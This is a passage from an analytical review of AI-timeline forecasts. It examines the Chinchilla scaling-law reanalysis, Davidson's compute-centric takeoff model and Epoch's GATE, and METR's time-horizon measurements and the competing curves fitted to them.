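### Changing the numbers

In *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis changed the inputs to Epoch's interactive model, starting from a version with a median of 2033 rather than the 2029 that Epoch's page now shows. Its researchers also put Epoch's re-estimated scaling law into a separate notebook. The notebook's assumptions differ from the interactive model's, so only the change in the notebook's date is informative.

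| Change | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges 5 to 100 times slower than ideal, instead of about 7 to 433 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Human judges 2 to 5 times slower than ideal | 2033 | 2076 |
| Indistinguishable text ten times as long | 2033 | 2057 |
| Re-estimated scaling law, in the notebook | 2054 | 2044 |

Convergence Analysis found none of these inputs wildly implausible. Changes in the other direction had little effect, and the earliest median it could produce was 2025, partly because the model rules out requirements that past training runs would already have met. The large shifts come from the shape of the curve, on which each tenfold increase in the length of the text requires millions of times more compute. In the projections, compute takes decades to grow that much.

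The re-estimated law came from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They had no access to DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from the position of each point and loss from its colour. They then fitted the same equation to 240 of them:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

DeepMind's version fitted these points poorly, for two reasons. The published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The optimiser had also stopped before finding the best fit, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed. The early stop also explained the paper's implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

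DeepMind's fitting mistake made the form of its equation look wrong. The fitted equation recommended about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, while DeepMind's two other methods recommended about 20, close to what Chinchilla itself used. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the same form properly and also got about 20. However, they left out five runs with very little data for their size, which the equation fit badly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a later reanalysis, found that the advice on balancing parameters and data holds up under various changes to the analysis. This supports the recommended ratio, but the direct approach also needs the size of the remaining gap at scales far beyond the data.

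For Chinchilla, that gap falls from 0.227 to 0.157 nats, and the compute needed to reach the paper-length threshold falls from about 10^31 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Convergence Analysis saw a similar drop in the notebook, where the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

Epoch's interactive model had already put distributions on the four fitted constants, but some were far too narrow. It gave B a mean of 411 and a standard deviation of 25, so the new estimate of 2,085 is 67 standard deviations from the mean. Better distributions would fix this, but they would not test four assumptions behind every date in the table: that the power law continues, that E equals the entropy of text, that convincing text shows competence, and that one multiplier describes human judges.

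Even the ordinary uncertainty about the constants is larger than a single fit suggests. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs, including Epoch's reconstruction, and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, fits to the same dataset differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure stopped short of the best fit, but in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

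### Does loss or compute predict performance on tasks?

Nobody has trained a model anywhere near the paper-length threshold, but researchers can check whether lower loss predicts better results on ordinary benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how performance relates to loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved along a smooth, predictable curve. On the others, as loss fell, performance worsened, rose and then dropped, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to predict, or showed no trend.

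The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, training on the RedPajama collection looked better than training on the web text C4 when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on computer code. The 39% comes from one study's models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate. In a second set of models, for example, a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

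Loss is a better guide to ability when models are trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on one fixed collection have similar abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their architectures vary randomly. The relationship between loss and ability still varies greatly between tasks, and ability doesn't always rise as loss falls. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that a shifted power law (a power law with added constants) relates a model's loss on one kind of text to its loss on another, and concludes that training data determines which law applies. This gives some support for extending a scaling law from internet text to science, but not for keeping the same constants.

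Some researchers skip the loss and predict scores from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training experiments and twelve benchmarks. They proposed

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. A power law in accuracy itself would bend only one way, while the measured scores followed an S-shape, which this formula can produce.

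Krajewski and colleagues fitted their basic formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of larger ones, trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. A more flexible curve with a break in it had an average error of 2.5 points, though each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. Predicting scores through an intermediate measure such as loss was less accurate, because errors in the two steps compounded. In this test, they kept the training recipe and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Their basic formula also includes the assumption that enough compute brings any score to 100%.

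Their success is consistent with the irregular results that Lourie and colleagues found. Prediction works for short extrapolations when developers change little except scale, but over the years a forecast covers, they also change the data, architecture and training methods. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge, and tries to make such predictions without a fixed formula.

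Researchers are also still revising the form of the Chinchilla equation. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version that adds an exponent to the two fractions taken together:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

On a full grid of training runs, both equations explained more than 99% of the variation in loss, and their errors far outside the fitted range were similar, at 2.3 for the new form and 2.5 for the old. On a sparser, L-shaped selection of the runs, the errors were 1.6 for the new form and 9.8 for the old. A modified Chinchilla fit did better than both on the full grid, with an error of 0.8. In the direct approach, γ multiplies the rate at which the gap closes, so a value of 0.9 with the other constants unchanged would mean that halving the gap takes about 145 times the compute instead of 88.

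None of this work tests the human judge or the step to competence. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested ways to test both. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and be rewarded for saying quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. Experimenters could then compare their speed with an ideal judge's. Researchers could also apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare the predicted compute for human-level play with the compute it actually took.

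## Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, which tie automation to compute

Cotra's report and the direct approach both estimate the amount of compute at which AI becomes transformative. Less capable AI could bring that point closer by doing some of the research itself. Davidson (2023) modelled this effect for Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. His simulations gave a median of about three years.

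### From effective compute to a share of tasks

Davidson measures AI's ability by the share of cognitive tasks it could automate, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his work, weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber working out how to fix a problem. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does the task. At a 20% share, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

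Davidson's model maps effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate. His best guess is that 10^32 FLOP of training compute at 2020 efficiency is enough to automate 20% of tasks, and 10^36 FLOP is enough for 100%. For his simulations, he took the range for the 100% requirement from the biological anchors and raised it tenfold, because automating every cognitive task is a higher bar than transforming the world.

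The ratio between the two amounts, 10,000 or four factors of ten, is the "effective FLOP gap". The evidence for its size is thin. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies about five factors of ten. A comparison with human brains gives about two factors of ten. A brain 10% larger goes with roughly 5 more IQ points, so by a bold extrapolation a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, and an AI model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute. But if full automation requires training on tasks that take months, the gap would be more than five factors of ten. Davidson settled on four and thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

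### How the gap sets the length of takeoff

The effective compute of the largest training run is a product of three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

If only people do the research, Davidson expects this product to grow by about 0.7 factors of ten a year at first. Part of that growth comes from giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. Once that share stops rising, growth falls to about 0.4 factors of ten a year. If the rising share contributes one factor of ten in total, closing a 10,000-fold gap requires three more at the slower rate, which takes 7.5 years.

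| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Length of takeoff without AI research |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 years |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years |
| 10,000-fold | 7.5 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 12.5 years |
| 100,000,000-fold | 17.5 years |

The second and third rows match Davidson's rounded figures of two to three years and about eight years, and the other rows use the same growth rates. The length of takeoff varies more than twelvefold across the gaps he found plausible.

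His full model adds research by AI. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can move to the tasks that remain, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI workers may also be far more numerous than the people they replace, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck. The largest possible increase is

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ),

where ρ describes how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. Davidson guesses that ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of research tasks then multiplies a year's research by 1.25 to 2, and automating half of them multiplies it by 2 to 8.

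More research produces better hardware and software, though with diminishing returns. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Better hardware and software raise effective compute, which automates more tasks and speeds up research again. The model also assumes that investors "wake up" when AI could automate 6% of tasks, and that spending then grows faster. Shortages of equipment and of compute for experiments can slow this feedback loop, and researchers disagree about how far AI labour can replace that compute.

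With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff in the full model lasts about 12 years if AI does no research and about 5 years if it does. The 12 years is longer than the 7.5 years in the table because the full model includes more bottlenecks. Full automation arrives in 2044, while the biological anchors give 2050 for the same compute requirement. Letting AI make up for less training by thinking longer moves the best-guess date earlier by about another five years.

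A wider gap makes takeoff longer but can bring full automation sooner. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP either way, a wider gap means AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute, so it starts speeding up research earlier.

### What the simulations varied

Epoch AI programmed the model, ran the simulations, and built a website where anyone can enter their own inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website.

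Davidson gave each input a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, then ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random between these limits. The draws were correlated, so fast growth in one kind of AI spending usually came with fast growth in the others. If a set of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, the simulation drew again. The median date for full automation was 2043. A tenth of the runs reached it before 2030, and at least a tenth had not reached it by 2100. The compute requirement in these runs had a median near 10^36 FLOP. When Davidson replaced it with a distribution centred near 10^31, the median date for full automation moved to 2034.

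He also changed one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. The compute requirement for full automation had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the gap. These two inputs set the link between compute and automation. The loss of efficiency when more researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research came next. Three others mattered less: how much easier research is to automate than other work, how strongly the remaining human tasks hold research back, and the extent to which longer thinking can replace training.

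None of these tests changed the assumption that one number, effective compute, determines the share of tasks AI can do. In the model, a system trained with 10^28 FLOP and algorithms 10,000 times as efficient as those of 2020 has the same abilities as one trained with 10^31 FLOP and algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020. The share always rises smoothly with effective compute. The model has no term for training data and no delay between developing an AI system and using it.

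Davidson lists these limits and used his own judgment to adjust his forecast for them. He raised the probability of a takeoff of under a year by about ten percentage points, mainly because a sudden jump in ability could cross even a wide gap. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates overall by about 30% to allow for gathering data and deploying AI.

| Percentile | Length of takeoff in the simulations | Davidson's own forecast |
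|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's adjustments barely moved the median, but they raised the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th from about 16 to about 67. This implies that, in his judgement, the simulations left out a good deal of uncertainty that comes from the model's form. His adjustments are sensible, but another forecaster with the same simulations could easily have chosen different ones.

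### What GATE adds

Davidson set the growth of AI spending by hand and called his assumptions about it "hacky". Epoch AI's *GATE*, published in March 2025, makes spending part of the calculation. Its first module turns investment into effective compute, and its second turns effective compute into automated tasks. The third calculates what the economy produces with human workers, AI and other capital. Some of that output is then invested in more AI, which is the input to the first module.

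In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much people consume and how much to invest in chips, AI research and other capital, so as to maximise the value of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner foresees the benefits of automation, so investment can rise before AI has automated much. In Davidson's model, spending accelerates only once AI can do 6% of tasks.

*GATE* distinguishes compute for training AI from compute for running it. Together they determine how many tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available for each. The model projects economic growth, consumption, investment, compute use and the share of tasks automated over time. With its median inputs, it predicts AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares its own model with earlier ones.

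Sensitivity analysis in *GATE* is largely up to the user, who can change inputs on a website. These include how strongly AI and human work depend on each other, the returns to research, the cost of expanding quickly, the limits of hardware efficiency and the compute needed for full automation. Users can also change some of the structure:

- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can all move to other tasks, or all leave the labour force.
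- The economy can depend on a resource that investment cannot increase, such as land.
- The planner can be uncertain how much compute automation requires, and learn from what happens. Epoch AI expects this to reduce investment.
- The planner can undervalue research because some of its benefits go to others, and so invest too little in it.

These options change how the economy responds to automation, but not what automation depends on. Even when the planner is uncertain, it is unsure only how much effective compute each level of automation takes. No combination of the options represents a world in which effective compute is the wrong measure.

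*GATE* describes several simplifications besides the missing data term and the single index of progress. The list of tasks is fixed, although automation could create new ones. One simple rule determines which tasks AI takes over, without distinguishing manual from cognitive work or routine from non-routine work. The model also leaves out productivity growth from research unrelated to AI, and its treatment of consumer demand is basic.

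### A dispute about the shape of the curve

A critic who read the code of Davidson's model found that it uses the requirement and the gap to set the compute needed for every level of automation, including levels below 20%. If the gap is g orders of magnitude, AI needs 1.5g/7 orders of magnitude less compute to do 10% of tasks than to do 20%, and 2.5g/7 orders of magnitude less to do 5%. Widening the gap therefore reduces the compute needed for the easiest tasks relative to the compute needed for 20%.

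If a forecaster raises the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but keeps the estimate of 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks, the compute needed for 6% of tasks falls from about 10^30.7 to 10^29.7 FLOP. Investors ramp up spending at that 6% threshold, and in the critic's test they did so about two and a half years sooner. But learning that the hardest research is harder to automate than expected is no reason to think that proofreading is easier to automate.

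The critic rewrote this code so that the lower levels depend only on the 20% level. Revising the assumption about the hardest tasks then left the early milestones unchanged, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. The critic also tried the opposite case, in which a new algorithmic trick lets AI go from automating 20% of tasks to 100% with almost no extra compute. This brought full automation forward by a little over a year with the original curve and by 3.4 years with the new one.

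Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they are probably also closer together below it. That is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has evidence only about the hardest tasks. In these examples, the shape of the curve changed the results by about two and a half years. Lowering the compute requirement in Davidson's simulations changed the median date by nine years, so the curve's shape may matter less than its position.

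The critic's wider objection is that we can learn about the world from a model's results only if we have independent reasons to think its equations describe how things interact. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation comes earlier. This is true in the model when only the gap changes, but in reality whatever slows takeoff could change other inputs too. Practical obstacles to using AI might widen the gap, make it harder for AI to compensate for scarce human work, and reduce demand for AI that thinks for a long time. When the critic changed all three together, takeoff was slower and full automation came later.

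This objection also applies to informal adjustments, because asking whether each omission makes a predicted date too early or too late only makes sense if the rest of the model is roughly right.

### RAND's assessment and the case for explicit models

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues say that Davidson's model adds uncertain parameters that "dominate the output", particularly "the rate and ceiling of AI automation of research tasks". They also find that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model independently. Epoch AI wrote the code for the model, but did so as part of Davidson's project.

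The review summarises other people's work and does not test the model. Davidson's ranking of inputs partly supports the review's judgement. The requirement and the gap, which largely determine how fast AI can take over tasks, rank highest, but the inputs specific to research tasks rank lower. The review also describes takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman AI, whereas Davidson's period ends when AI reaches human level. Language models drafted the review, and the researchers' checks missed this error. It doesn't affect their point about replication, which is the stronger of their two points.

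Sarma and colleagues think the model is valuable mainly because it makes its assumptions explicit. It shows that disagreement over whether AI will arrive gradually or suddenly is largely about how fast automation will go. The AI Futures Project similarly defends modelling as a way to openly weigh considerations that forecasters would otherwise weigh in their heads. A reviewer of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's shorter post on the subject, calls the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

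The dispute about the curve is good evidence for this defence. Because the code was public, the critic could find the rule for easy tasks, replace it and measure the difference. An intuitive forecast could rely on the same rule without anyone noticing. But the website mainly helps people who accept the link between compute and automation and disagree about the numbers. Someone who thinks progress depends on data, or on a method nobody has invented, can't represent that view by changing the inputs.

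### Better inputs and the same equations

According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and algorithms move the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In a review that Davidson encouraged him to publish, Kannegieter gives five arguments for moving the dates later.

Changing the inputs but not the equations moved the forecast by about ten years. Newer data may not explain all of the change, since about half of the shift in Crox's update came from lowering the compute requirement, which is a judgement about how automation depends on compute.

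The earlier date does not confirm the model's structure. Researchers can use data on compute and algorithms to correct a forecast of effective compute, but not to determine what share of tasks a given amount will automate. To test that, they would have to measure the share, and Davidson says in the *Takeoff speeds report* that quantities of this kind are mostly "not straightforwardly measurable".

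The updated version of Davidson's model and *GATE* give dates only a few years apart, but the two estimates are not independent. Both models get their compute requirement from the biological anchors method, as the AI Futures Project points out, and both make automation depend on effective compute. If the assumed link between compute and automation is wrong, both dates are probably wrong in the same direction.

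## METR's time horizons and the curves that fit them equally well

Davidson could not measure the share of tasks that AI can do, so his model infers it from compute. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead gives AI systems tasks of known length, finds how long a task each system can handle (its time horizon), and plots the results against release dates. A forecast made this way needs no estimate of the brain's computing power or the entropy of text, but it needs two curves. One relates a task's length to a system's chance of completing it, and the other describes how the time horizon grows over the years.

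### From 228 tasks to one number

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. Sixty-six of the tasks take only seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 are mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The last five, RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has tried or succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.

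Each AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each system. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives

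80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon and β determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR points out that improving on the hardest tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon.

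A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Length is one of several things that make a task hard for AI.

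The second curve comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method. They took the leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log h = a + b × release date.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours, in mid-2029.

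To test how far that date might move, Kwa and colleagues randomly varied the tasks, attempts, models and human times, and refitted the straight line 10,000 times for each kind of change. This gave an 80% interval about two years wide. They say most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes to the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which the interval doesn't account for.

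### Other curves for the same successes and failures

The logistic curve fits easy tasks poorly. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people a few minutes, which a steep curve would make almost impossible. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, and it falls to 50% at a greater task length. Results on tasks longer than 30 hours could offset this, but the data include none. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

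The same note includes about a dozen other ways of fitting the results. One gives every AI system the same slope, β. Another caps the chance of success at 99.5%, since even trivial tasks sometimes go wrong. Others replace the logistic with a curve that allows for more unexpected failures on easy tasks, or use no formula and average the results for tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the system most sensitive to the choice of method, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon.

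The next table compares the standard result with four variations. Figures marked "about" follow from percentage changes that METR published.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 12.0 hours | about 70 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| One slope for all AI systems | about 8.4 hours | about 96 minutes |
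| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | about 51 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |

To compare the curves, METR hid one system's results on a whole family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. It repeated this for every system and family. The logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems had the smallest error on both measures, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. This curve gives a horizon about 30% shorter than the published 12 hours, but the evidence for preferring it is modest because several other curves, including the standard one, predicted nearly as well.

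The fall to 7.2 hours on private tasks has a different cause. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, including all five in RE-Bench, so a developer could have trained on them. Opus 4.6 did far better on RE-Bench than Opus 4.5. It always solved one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and raised the success rate on two others from 25% to 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that a handful of tasks can change a horizon a lot. When METR removed the public tasks, most other models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%.

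Lowering every model's horizon by the same proportion changes a forecast relatively little. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. Halving the horizon delays the date when the horizon reaches one month by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

But the choices in the table mostly affect the newest and strongest models, so they also affect how fast progress appears to be. In April 2026, Lee noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. A doubling time of four months would predict a gain of about 40%, so this looks like a sharp acceleration. On private tasks alone, however, Opus 4.6 would be only about 20% ahead. Whether it appears well above the trend or below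 it thus depends on whether five public research problems are counted.

### The choice of tasks

METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. It calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and estimates from reasonable alternative analyses generally fall inside it.

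This is good evidence that the curve matters less, but random draws from the existing tasks cannot show how AI would do on kinds of task METR never included. All the tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. But AI improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks, so the limited selection may distort the level of the horizon more than its growth.

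Horizons also vary between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other domains, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because AI systems perceived the screen poorly.

Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers to fix problems in METR's code, because they didn't know the code. Even among contractors, METR estimates that only 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, since tasks whose length is overestimated are more likely to be among them. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR warns that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

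### Four shapes of growth

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyses METR's data to test the straight line through the horizons. Its author used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that model m completes task i is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))),

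where θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but each task can also be harder or easier than its length suggests. This extra variation is large. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is about as difficult as a typical 47-minute task.

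Each model's ability depends on its release date through one of four curves, plus an adjustment for that model, since models released on the same day can differ. The curves are named for how ability grows, so "linear" means that horizons grow exponentially, as in METR's own forecast. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. The author associates the 125-year horizon with automated coding in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

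| Curve for ability | Effect on the horizon's doubling time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Can shorten or lengthen | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Shortens | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
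| Saturating | Lengthens until growth stops | Almost never | Almost never |

The four curves fit the data almost equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, were all about 0.067. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

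The three curves that keep rising give dates for a one-month horizon that differ by only ten months, less than the width of any one of their intervals. A forecaster who is sure that growth will not level off can therefore use any of the three without changing that date much. For a 125-year horizon, their dates differ by more than two and a half years. The saturating curve differs from all three at both horizons. This is the most serious form of the uncertainty, because adjusting the other three curves would not reveal it.

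The power law can represent growth that is faster or slower than exponential, and its fit favoured faster growth. This is evidence against a slowdown only for a forecaster who has already chosen a power law, because the saturating curve also fits well. The author also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. Fitting it requires a starting guess for that date, and the fitted date stayed close to the guess.

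### The reply from METR

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original 2025 paper, replied that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, while the reanalysis used only the newer set. He expected an exponential and a slightly faster power law to fit the whole period best, and the other curves to fit poorly. This was reasonable, because the original paper had used a longer record and found that an exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons, while a straight line in the horizon itself and a hyperbola both fitted badly.

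The author refitted all four curves to the combined data. Their predictive scores were now within about 3 points of each other and their Brier scores were all about 0.064, so the longer record did not show which curve fits best. The trend visibly steepens around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, and no single smooth curve fits this change well. Two straight lines joined at that point might fit better, but the author did not try this because the calculations took too long.

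If the trend did bend, a forecaster would need to know why. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers may have begun training models to take many actions in a row. The same bend could come from a one-off gain, after which growth could return to its earlier rate, or from the first of several similar gains, which could keep growth at the faster rate.

The post's other claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold, held up less well. The author distinguished the chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length from the average chance over all tasks of that length, which very hard tasks pull down. Kwa replied that METR's published figure is already closer to that average, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks together, and the author agreed that the post had described METR's method wrongly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model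 and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that the post counted errors in researchers' estimates of task length as real differences in difficulty.

The forecast still depends on how the horizon is defined. Under exponential growth, the post's date for a one-month horizon at 80% success is February 2029 for a task of average difficulty and October 2030 for the average over all tasks. This 20-month gap is larger than the ten-month spread among the three rising curves at 50% success.

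### Why the past record leaves the shape open

The curves tie partly because the predictive test leaves out individual results. The model behind a hidden result has usually attempted many other tasks, and those attempts reveal its ability whichever curve relates ability to release date. A harder test would hide all results from the newest models and compare how well each curve predicted them. With so few leading models, this might not produce a clear winner, but it would test extrapolation, which forecasts require.

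The curves are also nearly the same shape where there are data. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and so does a curve whose growth rate has risen only slightly. METR rejects a logistic curve for the growth in horizons because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to estimate the ceiling, but they don't show that there isn't one.

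The case for acceleration has the same limitation. An AI system that could complete every task expert humans can, with at least 80% success, would have an infinite 80% horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system could arrive. Kwa and colleagues accept this argument, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration should begin. METR says there is little data on how strong it will be.

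Errors in measuring how long tasks take people can look like a change in the trend. For most of its longer tasks, METR has only estimates of these times. If researchers systematically overestimate the times for long tasks, the newest models' horizons will be too long, and progress will seem to speed up even if it is steady. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for several kinds of error in the human times. Each changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a consistent error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The check could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time.

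The time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need for a task. In its data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and late 2024, when o1 reached about 40. Even steady improvement in ability would have made horizons grow unusually fast in those years, so the shape of a curve fitted through that period may partly reflect the uneven scale.

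Longer horizons would provide a better test. The horizon doubles about ten and a half times between one month and 125 years. The dates in the reanalysis imply that each doubling takes an average of 4.4 months if growth is exponential and 2.4 months if ability follows the quadratic curve. In November 2027, when the quadratic curve reaches one month, the exponential would be at about a fifth of a month. This roughly fivefold gap is larger than METR's usual error of about a factor of two in each direction, but to detect it METR would need many tasks longer than 30 hours with reliable human completion times.

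Evidence for the saturating curve would require several generations of leading models to fall below the exponential, on tasks hard enough that the suite did not limit their scores. One model below the exponential would not be enough, since models released at the same time often have different time horizons. Evidence about what drives the trend would also help, for instance if growth in horizons slowed when growth in compute did.

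### The measurement in late 2026

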